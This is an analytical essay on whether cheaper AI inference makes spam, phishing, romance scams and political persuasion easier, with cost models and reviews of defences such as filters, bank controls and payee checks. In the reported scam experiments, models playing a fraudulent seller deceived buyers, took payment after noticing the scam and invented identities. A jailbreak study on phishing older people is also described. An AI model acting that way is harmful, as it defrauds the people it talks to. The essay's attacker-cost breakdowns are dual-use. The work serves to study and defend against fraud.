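Filtering was much more successful at keeping spam from readers. Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to Storm's delivery lists to see what arrived. About seven in 100,000 pharmacy emails reached the inbox at Gmail, two in 100,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through 131 in 100,000. They also found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

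Providers also block machines with a record of sending spam. Of the Storm workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blacklist at some point. Half of those added during the study were listed within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions. Blacklisting does not depend on the wording of a message, so fluent AI-written text should not help a spammer get past it.

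Reputation systems work because most legitimate email comes from familiar addresses. Liu cites figures from the security company CipherTrust, according to which about 50 million known internet addresses sent 70% of all email, and more than 95% of the email from unfamiliar addresses was malicious. A provider can therefore be strict with new senders without affecting most legitimate ones, although this hurts the few new senders who are honest.

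None of this stopped spammers from sending. Estimates of spam's share of all email rose from 65% in 2004 to over 85% a few years later, though the two figures come from different companies. Kanich and colleagues explain that filters led spammers to vary their wording and send more, and that blacklists pushed them towards botnets. When another message costs almost nothing, a spammer can respond to a lower success rate by sending more. The filters protected readers, but providers still had to receive and sort the extra messages.

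### Banks as the narrowest point

A spammer also needs a website, a supplier and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the stage at which spammers had the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion spam links over three months and had automated browsers visit the advertised sites. They grouped sites with similar pages and traced them to 45 sales operations offering medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. Finally, they attempted 120 purchases with specially issued Visa cards to learn from the transaction records which bank received the money. Sellers' banks authorised 76 of the purchases.

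Only 13 banks appeared in those records, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and the Caribbean, handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. This percentage is based on the volume of spam, not the value of sales, and assumes each operation used the same bank for all its sites, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too, but sellers could replace them cheaply. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, yet a new domain could cost under $1. Hijacked computers sold for about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. But a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted these sellers as customers. When the researchers made more purchases four months later, they found only one new bank. They proposed that American card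 issuers refuse certain payments to the banks involved, since investigators could update a blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks.

Visa soon tightened its rules, and brand owners began filing complaints about sellers' accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales operations for two years and looked at the next purchase after an account went out of use. When nobody had complained about the account, 36% of these purchases went through the same bank and 18% failed. After a complaint, about 10% went through the same bank, 69% went through a different one and 21% failed.

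Most sellers survived a complaint by changing banks, but the change was expensive. Banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue to cover refunds, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million. Complaints hurt sellers of pirated software most, because one large manufacturer pursued all of them and each new account they opened. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for such software. The collapse of a Latvian bank at about the same time also contributed to the decline.

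Sellers adapted by trying to block investigators' test purchases. Some phoned new customers or demanded identity documents, though one marketer reported that only about 10% of orders then went through. Others disguised pharmacy sales as groceries or cosmetics. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

The history of spam fits the hypothesis that the main barriers to misuse are something other than the cost of producing messages. Filters limited how much spam people saw, and banks limited sellers' ability to collect money. Both are receiver-side safeguards that can work even when sending is cheap. Complaints to banks worked because the sellers needed card payments, but stopping many scams requires other payment controls.

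### curl's bug bounty

Unwanted messages are harder to defend against when they arrive through a channel that also carries messages the recipient needs. The software project curl, whose data-transfer tool has perhaps 30 billion installations, depends on outsiders to report security flaws. It used to pay for valid reports through a bug bounty. Submitting a report was free, but writing a convincing one took skill and time, which limited submissions. A language model can now write a 2,000-word report for about a third of a cent at Luna's prices. A volunteer still has to read it and investigate the supposed flaw.

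Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several measures against the resulting flood of false reports. He first added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, according to the Linux news site LWN. People answered truthfully for three or four reports, then stopped admitting they had used AI. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Opening new accounts also weakens the rate limits set by AI providers. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not stop the reports. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

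The number of reports then rose, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that their quality improved too. By late May the project was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, nearly all of the reports showed signs of AI assistance, and 15% to 16% identified a real vulnerability. At one report a day, that is about one real vulnerability a week.

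Closing the bounty probably reduced the number of junk reports. People who submitted hundreds of careless reports in the hope of a payment no longer had a reason to continue, while people who cared about the software or their own reputation still did. But the change in quality has other possible causes. AI models improved over the same months, and the project moved its reporting to GitHub when the bounty ended, then decided within a month to return to its previous platform, HackerOne, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again*. In an informal poll that Stenberg (2026) described in a letter of 11 April, more than 20 open-source projects confirmed that they had also seen an increase in good reports, which suggests that better models account for much of the improvement.

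The false reports and the good ones therefore cause different problems. A person who knowingly invents a flaw to collect a bounty is attempting fraud, though some who sent worthless reports may have believed the model's output. A correct report is useful even if AI wrote all of it. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Tsai quotes a Swedish news site's report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. An effective ban on AI would have excluded those too. The amount of legitimate work now overloads the project, especially since, as Stenberg notes, few reporters help fix what they find.

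## Personalised phishing and romance scams

Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money, or into installing harmful software. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person. The Storm botnet's pharmacy advertisements needed almost no work per recipient, but a tailored scam requires the scammer to research each victim beforehand or keep up a conversation afterwards. Language models can now do much of the research and the conversation.

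When people had to personalise scams by hand, scammers chose between sending crude messages to millions and careful ones to a few. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that the careful approach is profitable only if the targets are visibly worth more than average. Since a few people own much of the wealth, scammers who had to work on each target had good reason to ignore nearly everyone else.

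### Why crude scam emails made money

The best-known mass scam offers the recipient a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa in return for fees. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley asked why the senders kept using such a notorious story. In one online collection of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

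Herley argues that the email costs almost nothing to send, but the scammer then has to correspond with each person who replies, perhaps for weeks. That effort is wasted if the person backs out before paying. A more believable email would attract more victims, but also many more people who eventually become suspicious. The absurd story puts those people off before the scammer spends time on them.

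Suppose that a fraction d of the people who reply would end up paying. Each of them brings in a net gain G, and a conversation with anyone else costs C. Talking to everyone is profitable if

d > C / (G + C)

If a conversation takes $20 of labour and a paying victim brings in $2,000, the scammer needs about one victim per 100 replies to break even. If a model can hold the conversation for two cents, the scammer needs only about one per 100,000. The scammer then has little reason to discourage anybody and can open with a plausible message. Schneier on Security's *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* applies Herley's argument to chatbots in this way.

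Cheap conversation also reduces a scammer's risk of going broke. In another of Herley's examples, a scammer has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and can make money from one person in 1,000. The money runs out before the first success about 60% of the time. At two cents an attempt, the same budget would pay for 500,000 conversations, which would yield about 500 victims.

Scammers who can partly tell good targets from bad ones will approach the most promising first. Let t be the share of good targets they approach and f the share of bad ones. Their profit is highest where

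dt/df = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

where dt/df is the rate at which they gain good targets as they accept more bad ones. When good targets are rare, the right-hand side is large and the scammer has to be very selective. In one of Herley's cases, making good targets ten times rarer cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

Cheaper conversation has the opposite effect. In Herley's model, if one person in a million is a good target and G is 100 times C, a tenfold fall in C multiplies the number of victims by more than 100. This supports the hypothesis that cost was a barrier, but the effect is that large only where conversation makes up most of C and still costs a noticeable fraction of G.

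### The 2024 spear-phishing trial

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could also do the research that tailored emails require. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups.

The control group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers toned down until it passed common filters. Human experts wrote one email for the whole second group, inviting them to join a research project that would suit students of any subject. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote an individual message without human help. The same tool wrote the fourth group's emails, but a person could correct them before they were sent.

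| Email | Recipients who clicked the link | Time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes | −$4.00 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | −$2.00 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 minute | $94.80 |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | 4.4 minutes | $36.50 |

The tool found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they spent about 34 minutes on each. Correcting the AI's emails raised the cost but barely increased the number of clicks.

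The click rates are imprecise, because each group had only about 25 members. The profit estimates are even less certain, because nobody lost money in the trial and the researchers had to assume how many people who click would go on to pay. They used a rate of 2.35% from legitimate online marketing and assumed that a successful attack brings in $136. They valued the attacker's time at $5.47 an hour, an average Russian wage. At the average American wage of $34.55, the AI alone still made an estimated $65.70 an hour, while both manual methods lost more than $31. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that all the profit estimates are probably too high, because they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money.

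### What a tenfold price cut would save

With 54% of recipients clicking and 2.35% of those paying, about one email in 79 succeeds. At $136 per success, the average email brings in $1.72 before costs.

Heiding and colleagues spent about four cents per email on inference and one cent on internet domains, which a sender must keep replacing as spam filters start blocking them. A minute of labour at the Russian wage adds nine cents. They estimated that building the tool would take 260 hours and cost $16,120. The table spreads this cost over 100,000 emails and deducts a tenth of the proceeds, which money mules keep for passing the money on. The 100,000 emails and the one-tenth share are illustrative assumptions.

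| Cost per email, in cents | At 2024 token prices | At a tenth of those prices |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the money | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Building the tool | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Labour | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Inference | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Domains | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 47.4 | 43.8 |

Moving the money is the largest cost both before and after the price cut, and inference is only 8% of the total before it. The cut lowers the break-even success rate from about one in 405 emails to about one in 460. The actual rate is one in 79, so the campaign was already profitable. Heiding and colleagues, who did not include payments to money mules, calculated that the tool would pay for itself after 10,213 emails. With tokens at a tenth of the price, it would take about 9,990.

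The table leaves out the penalty for getting caught and the price of a contact list. Including either would make inference an even smaller share of the total. The participants had supplied their own addresses and fields of work, which made them easier to find online than strangers.

The result changes if models also replace the people. Suppose nobody spends time on individual emails, and the tool is practically free because an AI coding agent wrote it or another criminal shared it. Apart from the mules' share, the attacker then pays only five cents per email, four of them for inference. A tenfold cut in inference prices reduces the total to 1.4 cents and moves the break-even rate from about one in 2,450 to about one in 8,740. Cheaper tokens therefore matter most to an attacker who has already automated everything else, who can then profitably target people much less likely to fall for the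 scam.

### Later trials

A trial with older people found a much lower click rate. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, a rate of 4.5% per email sent.

This does not mean that older people are harder to deceive than students. The only personal detail in the one email that the paper prints in full is the recipient's name, whereas the 2024 tool researched each person. The volunteers also knew that they were in a study about email and received up to three messages within days, which may have made them cautious. The trial had no group that received human-written emails, so it cannot show whether AI made the messages more persuasive. It does suggest that 54% is a poor guide to results outside a university.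 At 4.5%, with the same assumed conversion rate, only one email in about 950 would make money, too few to cover the costs in the table above.

Newer models can also continue the conversation after the first message. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play a seller who offers free patio furniture on an online marketplace, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The instructions described the seller's job plainly without calling it a scam. Across 1,200 conversations, the same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded.

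The buyer paid in 61% of them, usually by the third exchange. Inference for both sides cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment, against a fee of $35 or $70. With the four cheapest models, it cost less than half a cent per payment. A tenfold cut in inference prices would therefore make practically no difference to the scam's profits.

Squire warns against applying the success rate to people, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation. The experiment is better evidence of whether models will act as the seller. Of the ten models tested, one refused every time, but eight complied in nearly all their conversations. In 133 cases, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning and took the money anyway.

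Only the guarded buyer, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found, resisted with much success. Some sellers got around this by making up an identity. Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer and received the money in all of them. Squire left out the work of creating marketplace accounts and listings, keeping them online and moving the money, and the cost of that work could still make the scam unprofitable.

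### Romance-baiting and its workforce

Romance-baiting, often called pig butchering, depends even more on conversation. The scammer spends weeks or months posing as a friend or romantic partner, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors who had been forced to write to victims. The others included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

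In a division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and gained their trust, mostly by exchanging scripted messages. The other 13% managed the operation, laundered the proceeds, ran the technology and took over each conversation when it was time to get the money. These percentages come from one division, but 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers.

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers mainly used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies, which they then copied into the chat. The researchers heard of no operation that had automated the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a provider for automated access to its models.

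That comparison has probably changed. Suppose a worker handles 25 conversations and sends 40 replies a day in each, and a model replacing the worker would have to read 5,000 tokens of instructions and chat history before every reply. The model would need five million input tokens a day. At $3 per million, Anthropic's price for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, that is $15. At the current price of GPT-5.6 Luna, it is $1. Feeding, housing and guarding a captive worker may well have cost the syndicate less than $15 a day, but can hardly cost less than $1. Another tenfold price cut would save only 90 cents a day. A more elaborate system would use several times as many tokens, so the exact price at which a model becomes cheaper than a worker is uncertain.

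Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do a scammer's job. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI, without knowing that either was an AI. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks. The AI system varied its timing, made small typing errors and kept daily summaries of the conversation. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007).

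The trial was too small to show that AI is better than an experienced scammer, and its human partners were university employees with six hours of training. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps. Volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while real targets can stop replying. Installing an app is a much smaller decision than investing one's savings. Still, the AI kept up the pretence for a week, and volunteers who became suspicious nearly always accepted its excuses.

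A syndicate that automated this work would still have other expenses. The insiders put the identity documents for a social media profile at $70 to $100, and a copy of an investment website at a little over $200. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so neither expense is much of an obstacle. Senior staff who can get victims to pay and channels for laundering the money are scarcer. Insiders consistently described the last stage of the scam, getting victims to pay, as too important to automate.

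### What the loss figures show

Reported fraud losses have risen while tokens have become cheaper. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before. Losses rose 26% to nearly $21 billion. IC3 attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud, which would include many romance-baiting losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, cost $3 billion. Romance and other confidence scams cost $929 million.

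The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. That is 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI. The FBI counted complaints that refer to AI, and few victims can know whether a model wrote the messages they received. Most of the volunteers in the WhatsApp trial did not notice, and the 34 insiders used ChatGPT daily, which the people they defrauded would have had no way to see. The FBI said its figure could be too low, but some victims may also wrongly blame AI for scams that people carried out by hand.

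Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show how much difference AI made. A gang that uses a model to translate its messages might have stolen the same money with a human translator. Estimating AI's effect would require comparing such gangs with similar ones that did not use AI, and nobody has that comparison.

The role of price is even harder to see. The cost of a given AI capability fell roughly 13-fold a year by Roodman's estimate, far more than losses rose, so losses do not move in proportion to token prices. But criminals may take years to reorganise, and cryptocurrency, law enforcement and people's willingness to report fraud all affect the totals. A few very large investment losses can also change the totals without any increase in the number of scams. AARP, the American organisation for older people, points out that many victims never report fraud.

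AI companies' own reports have the opposite limitation, because they describe confirmed misuse but only the cases the company found. Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks, and a similar report from Anthropic. A rising number of cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Neither company can detect scams that run on downloaded models.

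### Filters, decoys and safer logins

In the worked example, one email in 79 succeeds and the campaign breaks even at one in 405, so safeguards have to prevent about 80% of the successes to make it unprofitable. After a tenfold cut in token prices, they have to prevent 83%. For the fully automated version, they have to prevent 97% before the cut and 99% after it.

An AI filter might come close. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, many of them AI-written, and it marked 97% as suspicious. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but that sample is far too small to show how often it would block real mail. Attackers can also use the same model to revise a message until it passes. The filter may also be unable to detect fraud from the wording, since a fraudulent invitation can be identical to a genuine one.

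Defenders can also waste scammers' effort. Herley suggested adding convincing fake victims, which lowers the share of replies that lead to money. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to keep romance-baiting scammers talking, though its purpose is to study them.

*Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes a decoy that gives an automated scammer's model a mathematical task on which the model's own checks keep failing, so it uses more and more tokens. In one simulated case, the model used 249,813 tokens in 15 rounds. At Silicon Data's November average of 65 cents per million tokens, that would cost the scammer about 16 cents. The scammer could reduce this cost by limiting the length of unproductive chats, and each fall in token prices weakens the defence further. Decoys probably do more damage when they reach the senior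 staff who close the deal, because those people's time has not become cheaper.

Phishing-resistant login can make a stolen password useless, however persuasive the email. With a passkey or a hardware security key, the user's device holds a secret key that works only with the genuine website's address. A fake site receives no password and no response that it can reuse elsewhere. The protection depends on the service closing weaker routes, such as a password reset by text message. It does not protect victims who log in to their real bank and send the money themselves, as in romance and marketplace scams.

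### Stopping the payment

Banks can still intervene at the payment stage, as in the spam trade. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Payee checks compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Britain introduced them in 2020, and the EU has required them for euro transfers since October 2025. They work well when a criminal impersonates a known company, as in business email compromise, because the mule's account will usually be in a different name. They are weaker against a scammer who invents a persona, such as a furniture seller, because a model can easily give the persona the name on the mule's account.

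A payment delay gives the bank and the customer time to reconsider. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. This should help most against scams that rely on urgency, such as a fake call from a grandchild in trouble. A romance-baiting victim who has trusted the scammer for two months may confirm the payment anyway, and a model can coach the victim through the bank's questions at almost no cost. In that case, the delay helps only if the bank refuses the payment or somebody else talks to the victim.

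Liability rules give banks a reason to use these tools. Under rules that also took effect in October 2024, British banks must reimburse most customers whom scammers trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank loses money if it lets mules open accounts. Previously, the victim bore most of that loss. Reimbursement does not by itself reduce the scammer's income, and it could make some customers less careful. It deters fraud only to the extent that banks respond by blocking more payments and closing more mule accounts.

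Action against mules reduces the supply of usable accounts and raises the share of the proceeds that the remaining mules can demand. In the worked example, doubling their share from 10% to 20% would cost the attacker another 17 cents per email, nearly five times the saving from a tenfold cut in token prices. Each account also needs an identity that the bank will accept, and the bank can close the account after the first complaint.

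Cryptocurrency lets scammers avoid much of this protection. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts in four years. A victim often begins by sending money from a bank to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, so the payee's name matches. The British reimbursement rules do not cover the later transfer to the scammer. The bank and the exchange can still question an unusual payment, but neither can reverse the transfer once the cryptocurrency reaches the scammer's wallet.

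## Political persuasion and fake accounts

A propagandist does not need the audience to send money, so the bank checks that stop some scams do not help against political persuasion. The propagandist still has to write a message, get people to see it and change their minds, and cheaper inference directly lowers only the cost of writing.

### Writing the message

Governments were mass-producing political posts before language models could help. Using data that Twitter released about accounts it had removed, Musser estimated that operators linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted around 17 million tweets by the end of 2021. Some of these tweets came from crude automation, such as accounts that posted Quran verses.

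At Musser's average of 44 cents for a human-written post, ten million posts would cost $4.4 million. In 2023, GPT-4 could write them for about $24,000, assuming 40 tokens per post at $60 per million tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna can now write them for under $500.

Musser expected most operators to have a person check the drafts, however. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α how many times faster reviewing is than writing, and p the share of drafts that are usable. With inference costing i per draft, a usable post costs

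(w/(αL) + i) / p

compared with w/L for writing by hand. Because i is so small, the model saves money roughly when α is greater than 1/p. Across the range of wages and speeds that Musser considered plausible, the model broke even on average when 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it would save about $3 million on ten million posts. Even GPT-3 had kept to the intended argument in 16 of 18 propaganda articles in an experiment that Musser cites. Most of the possible saving was therefore probably available by 2023.

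### Changing a mind

Language models can also hold a conversation with each voter, which campaigns previously needed canvassers to do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. The discussions covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

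The average effect was 9.4 points, rising to 11.8 points with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
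| Choosing the best of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to choose among draft replies by predicting which would change the participant's opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Drafting 12 replies to send one uses at least 12 times as many output tokens, so in this case cheap inference does help make persuasion more effective. But a model that small costs so little to run that the expense of extra drafts was never much of an obstacle.

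The more persuasive methods tended to make models less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

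*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled people. The models' persuasive effect was 4.6 points larger than that of elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

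Among participants the researchers recontacted five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that starts early would therefore have to reach the same people again before the vote. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study, in which the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long without being paid.

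### The cost per persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included the cost of finding people willing to talk to a chatbot. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points at first and about five points after five weeks.

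If recruiting a person costs r, inference for the conversation costs i, and a fraction e of conversations produce an extra supporter, each persuaded voter costs

(r + i) / e

Chen and colleagues set e at 0.05, the five-week effect, and tried three ways of recruiting people. Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Inference added about five cents per conversation. A second set of advertisements offered $1 for taking part, and the third method used Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. Chen and colleagues give only the total cost for Prolific, so the table uses the same five cents as an estimate for inference there.

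| Recruitment | Recruiting, per conversation | Inference, per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter | With tokens at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ads | $3.63 | $0.05 | $74 | $73 |
| Meta ads with a $1 payment | $2.59 | $0.05 | $53 | $52 |
| Prolific | $2.34 | $0.05 | $48 | $47 |

Inference is 1% to 2% of the cost in each case, and making it free would save $1 per persuaded voter. "Persuaded" here means supporting a policy in a survey, which is easier to achieve than changing how someone votes.

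For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. They assumed that each viewing costs five cents and that the real-world effect is only 1% as large as in the survey, because people pay more attention to a video when a researcher asks them to. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, so the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

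This comparison favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues reduced video advertising's effect to 1% of what surveys measured, the lowest estimate from a panel of 12 experts, but did not reduce the chatbot's effect. At the panel's median estimate of 14%, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It would be cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods if it kept just over 2% of its survey effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real-world effect.

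The chatbot methods were also hard to scale up. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to win some 5,500 extra supporters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, only 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 supporters.

Better models could reduce the cost much more than cheaper tokens would. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that four models from 2025 raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the lasting effect also grew by half, the $74 in the table would fall to about $49. Even if the better model cost ten times as much to run, the total would be only about $55. A propagandist running this kind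 of campaign would therefore do best to pay for the most persuasive model available, almost regardless of the price of inference.

### The argument about AI swarms

A propagandist can avoid paying to recruit an audience by using fake accounts on platforms where that audience already spends time. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI will make this far more effective. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

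Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to run fake accounts. During its 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour. A swarm of AI-run accounts could work around the clock, find receptive communities, and test huge numbers of variations to find those that spread. It could also make a fringe opinion look popular. People often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to share it, so this might change minds without long debates.

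If they are right, cheap inference lowers the cost of reaching and persuading people as well as of writing. Running a swarm has certainly become affordable. Suppose 5,000 personas each read 100,000 tokens a day and write 20 short posts. That would have cost about $15,000 a day at the original GPT-4's prices, and it costs about $105 with Luna. Inference is a large part of the cost here, unlike in the chatbot campaigns, because no one has to recruit the audience or check the posts.

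It is much less certain that a swarm would work. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional, and their case rests more on what agents can do than on measured changes in opinion. The 2016 operation may also have failed because it got too little attention rather than because it had too few staff, in which case more posts would help little. Personas also have to pass as people, so they cannot send 300-word replies within a second. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, that speed and length accounted for the models' advantage over skilled debaters. A persona that writes at a human pace may still be as persuasive as a good debater and cost far less.

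### How far known operations have reached

Most of the influence operations AI companies have described reached few people. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It placed a cluster of accounts it named "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, meaning the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider audience.

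A more elaborate Russian campaign did only somewhat better. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website listed famous academics as its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. They used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute, and those posts typically got few views. Related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, which covers operations on several platforms that show some signs of reaching real audiences.

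In October 2026 OpenAI reported a much more successful operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which covers a Russian group that targeted Latin America and an Iranian group that invented journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, and the Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under false names.

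The Russian group's members mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. Cheap text therefore does not explain the group's success. The group ran a fake research centre that hired people in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees apparently did not know whom they were working for and produced much of the centre's published research themselves. Banning the group's ChatGPT accounts would not by itself close the centre.

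A single video can also reach a large audience. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group. The next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the accusation to people who asked about it.

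The operators therefore reached a large audience without paying for 850,000 advertisements or running thousands of personas. They then gained a second audience through the chatbots for free, though they may not have planned this. Such a campaign needs one convincing video and some luck, so cheaper tokens would save its operators very little. X's suspension of the account probably limited its further views, but came too late to stop the story. Nobody has measured how many viewers believed the accusation.

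### Operations that nobody has caught

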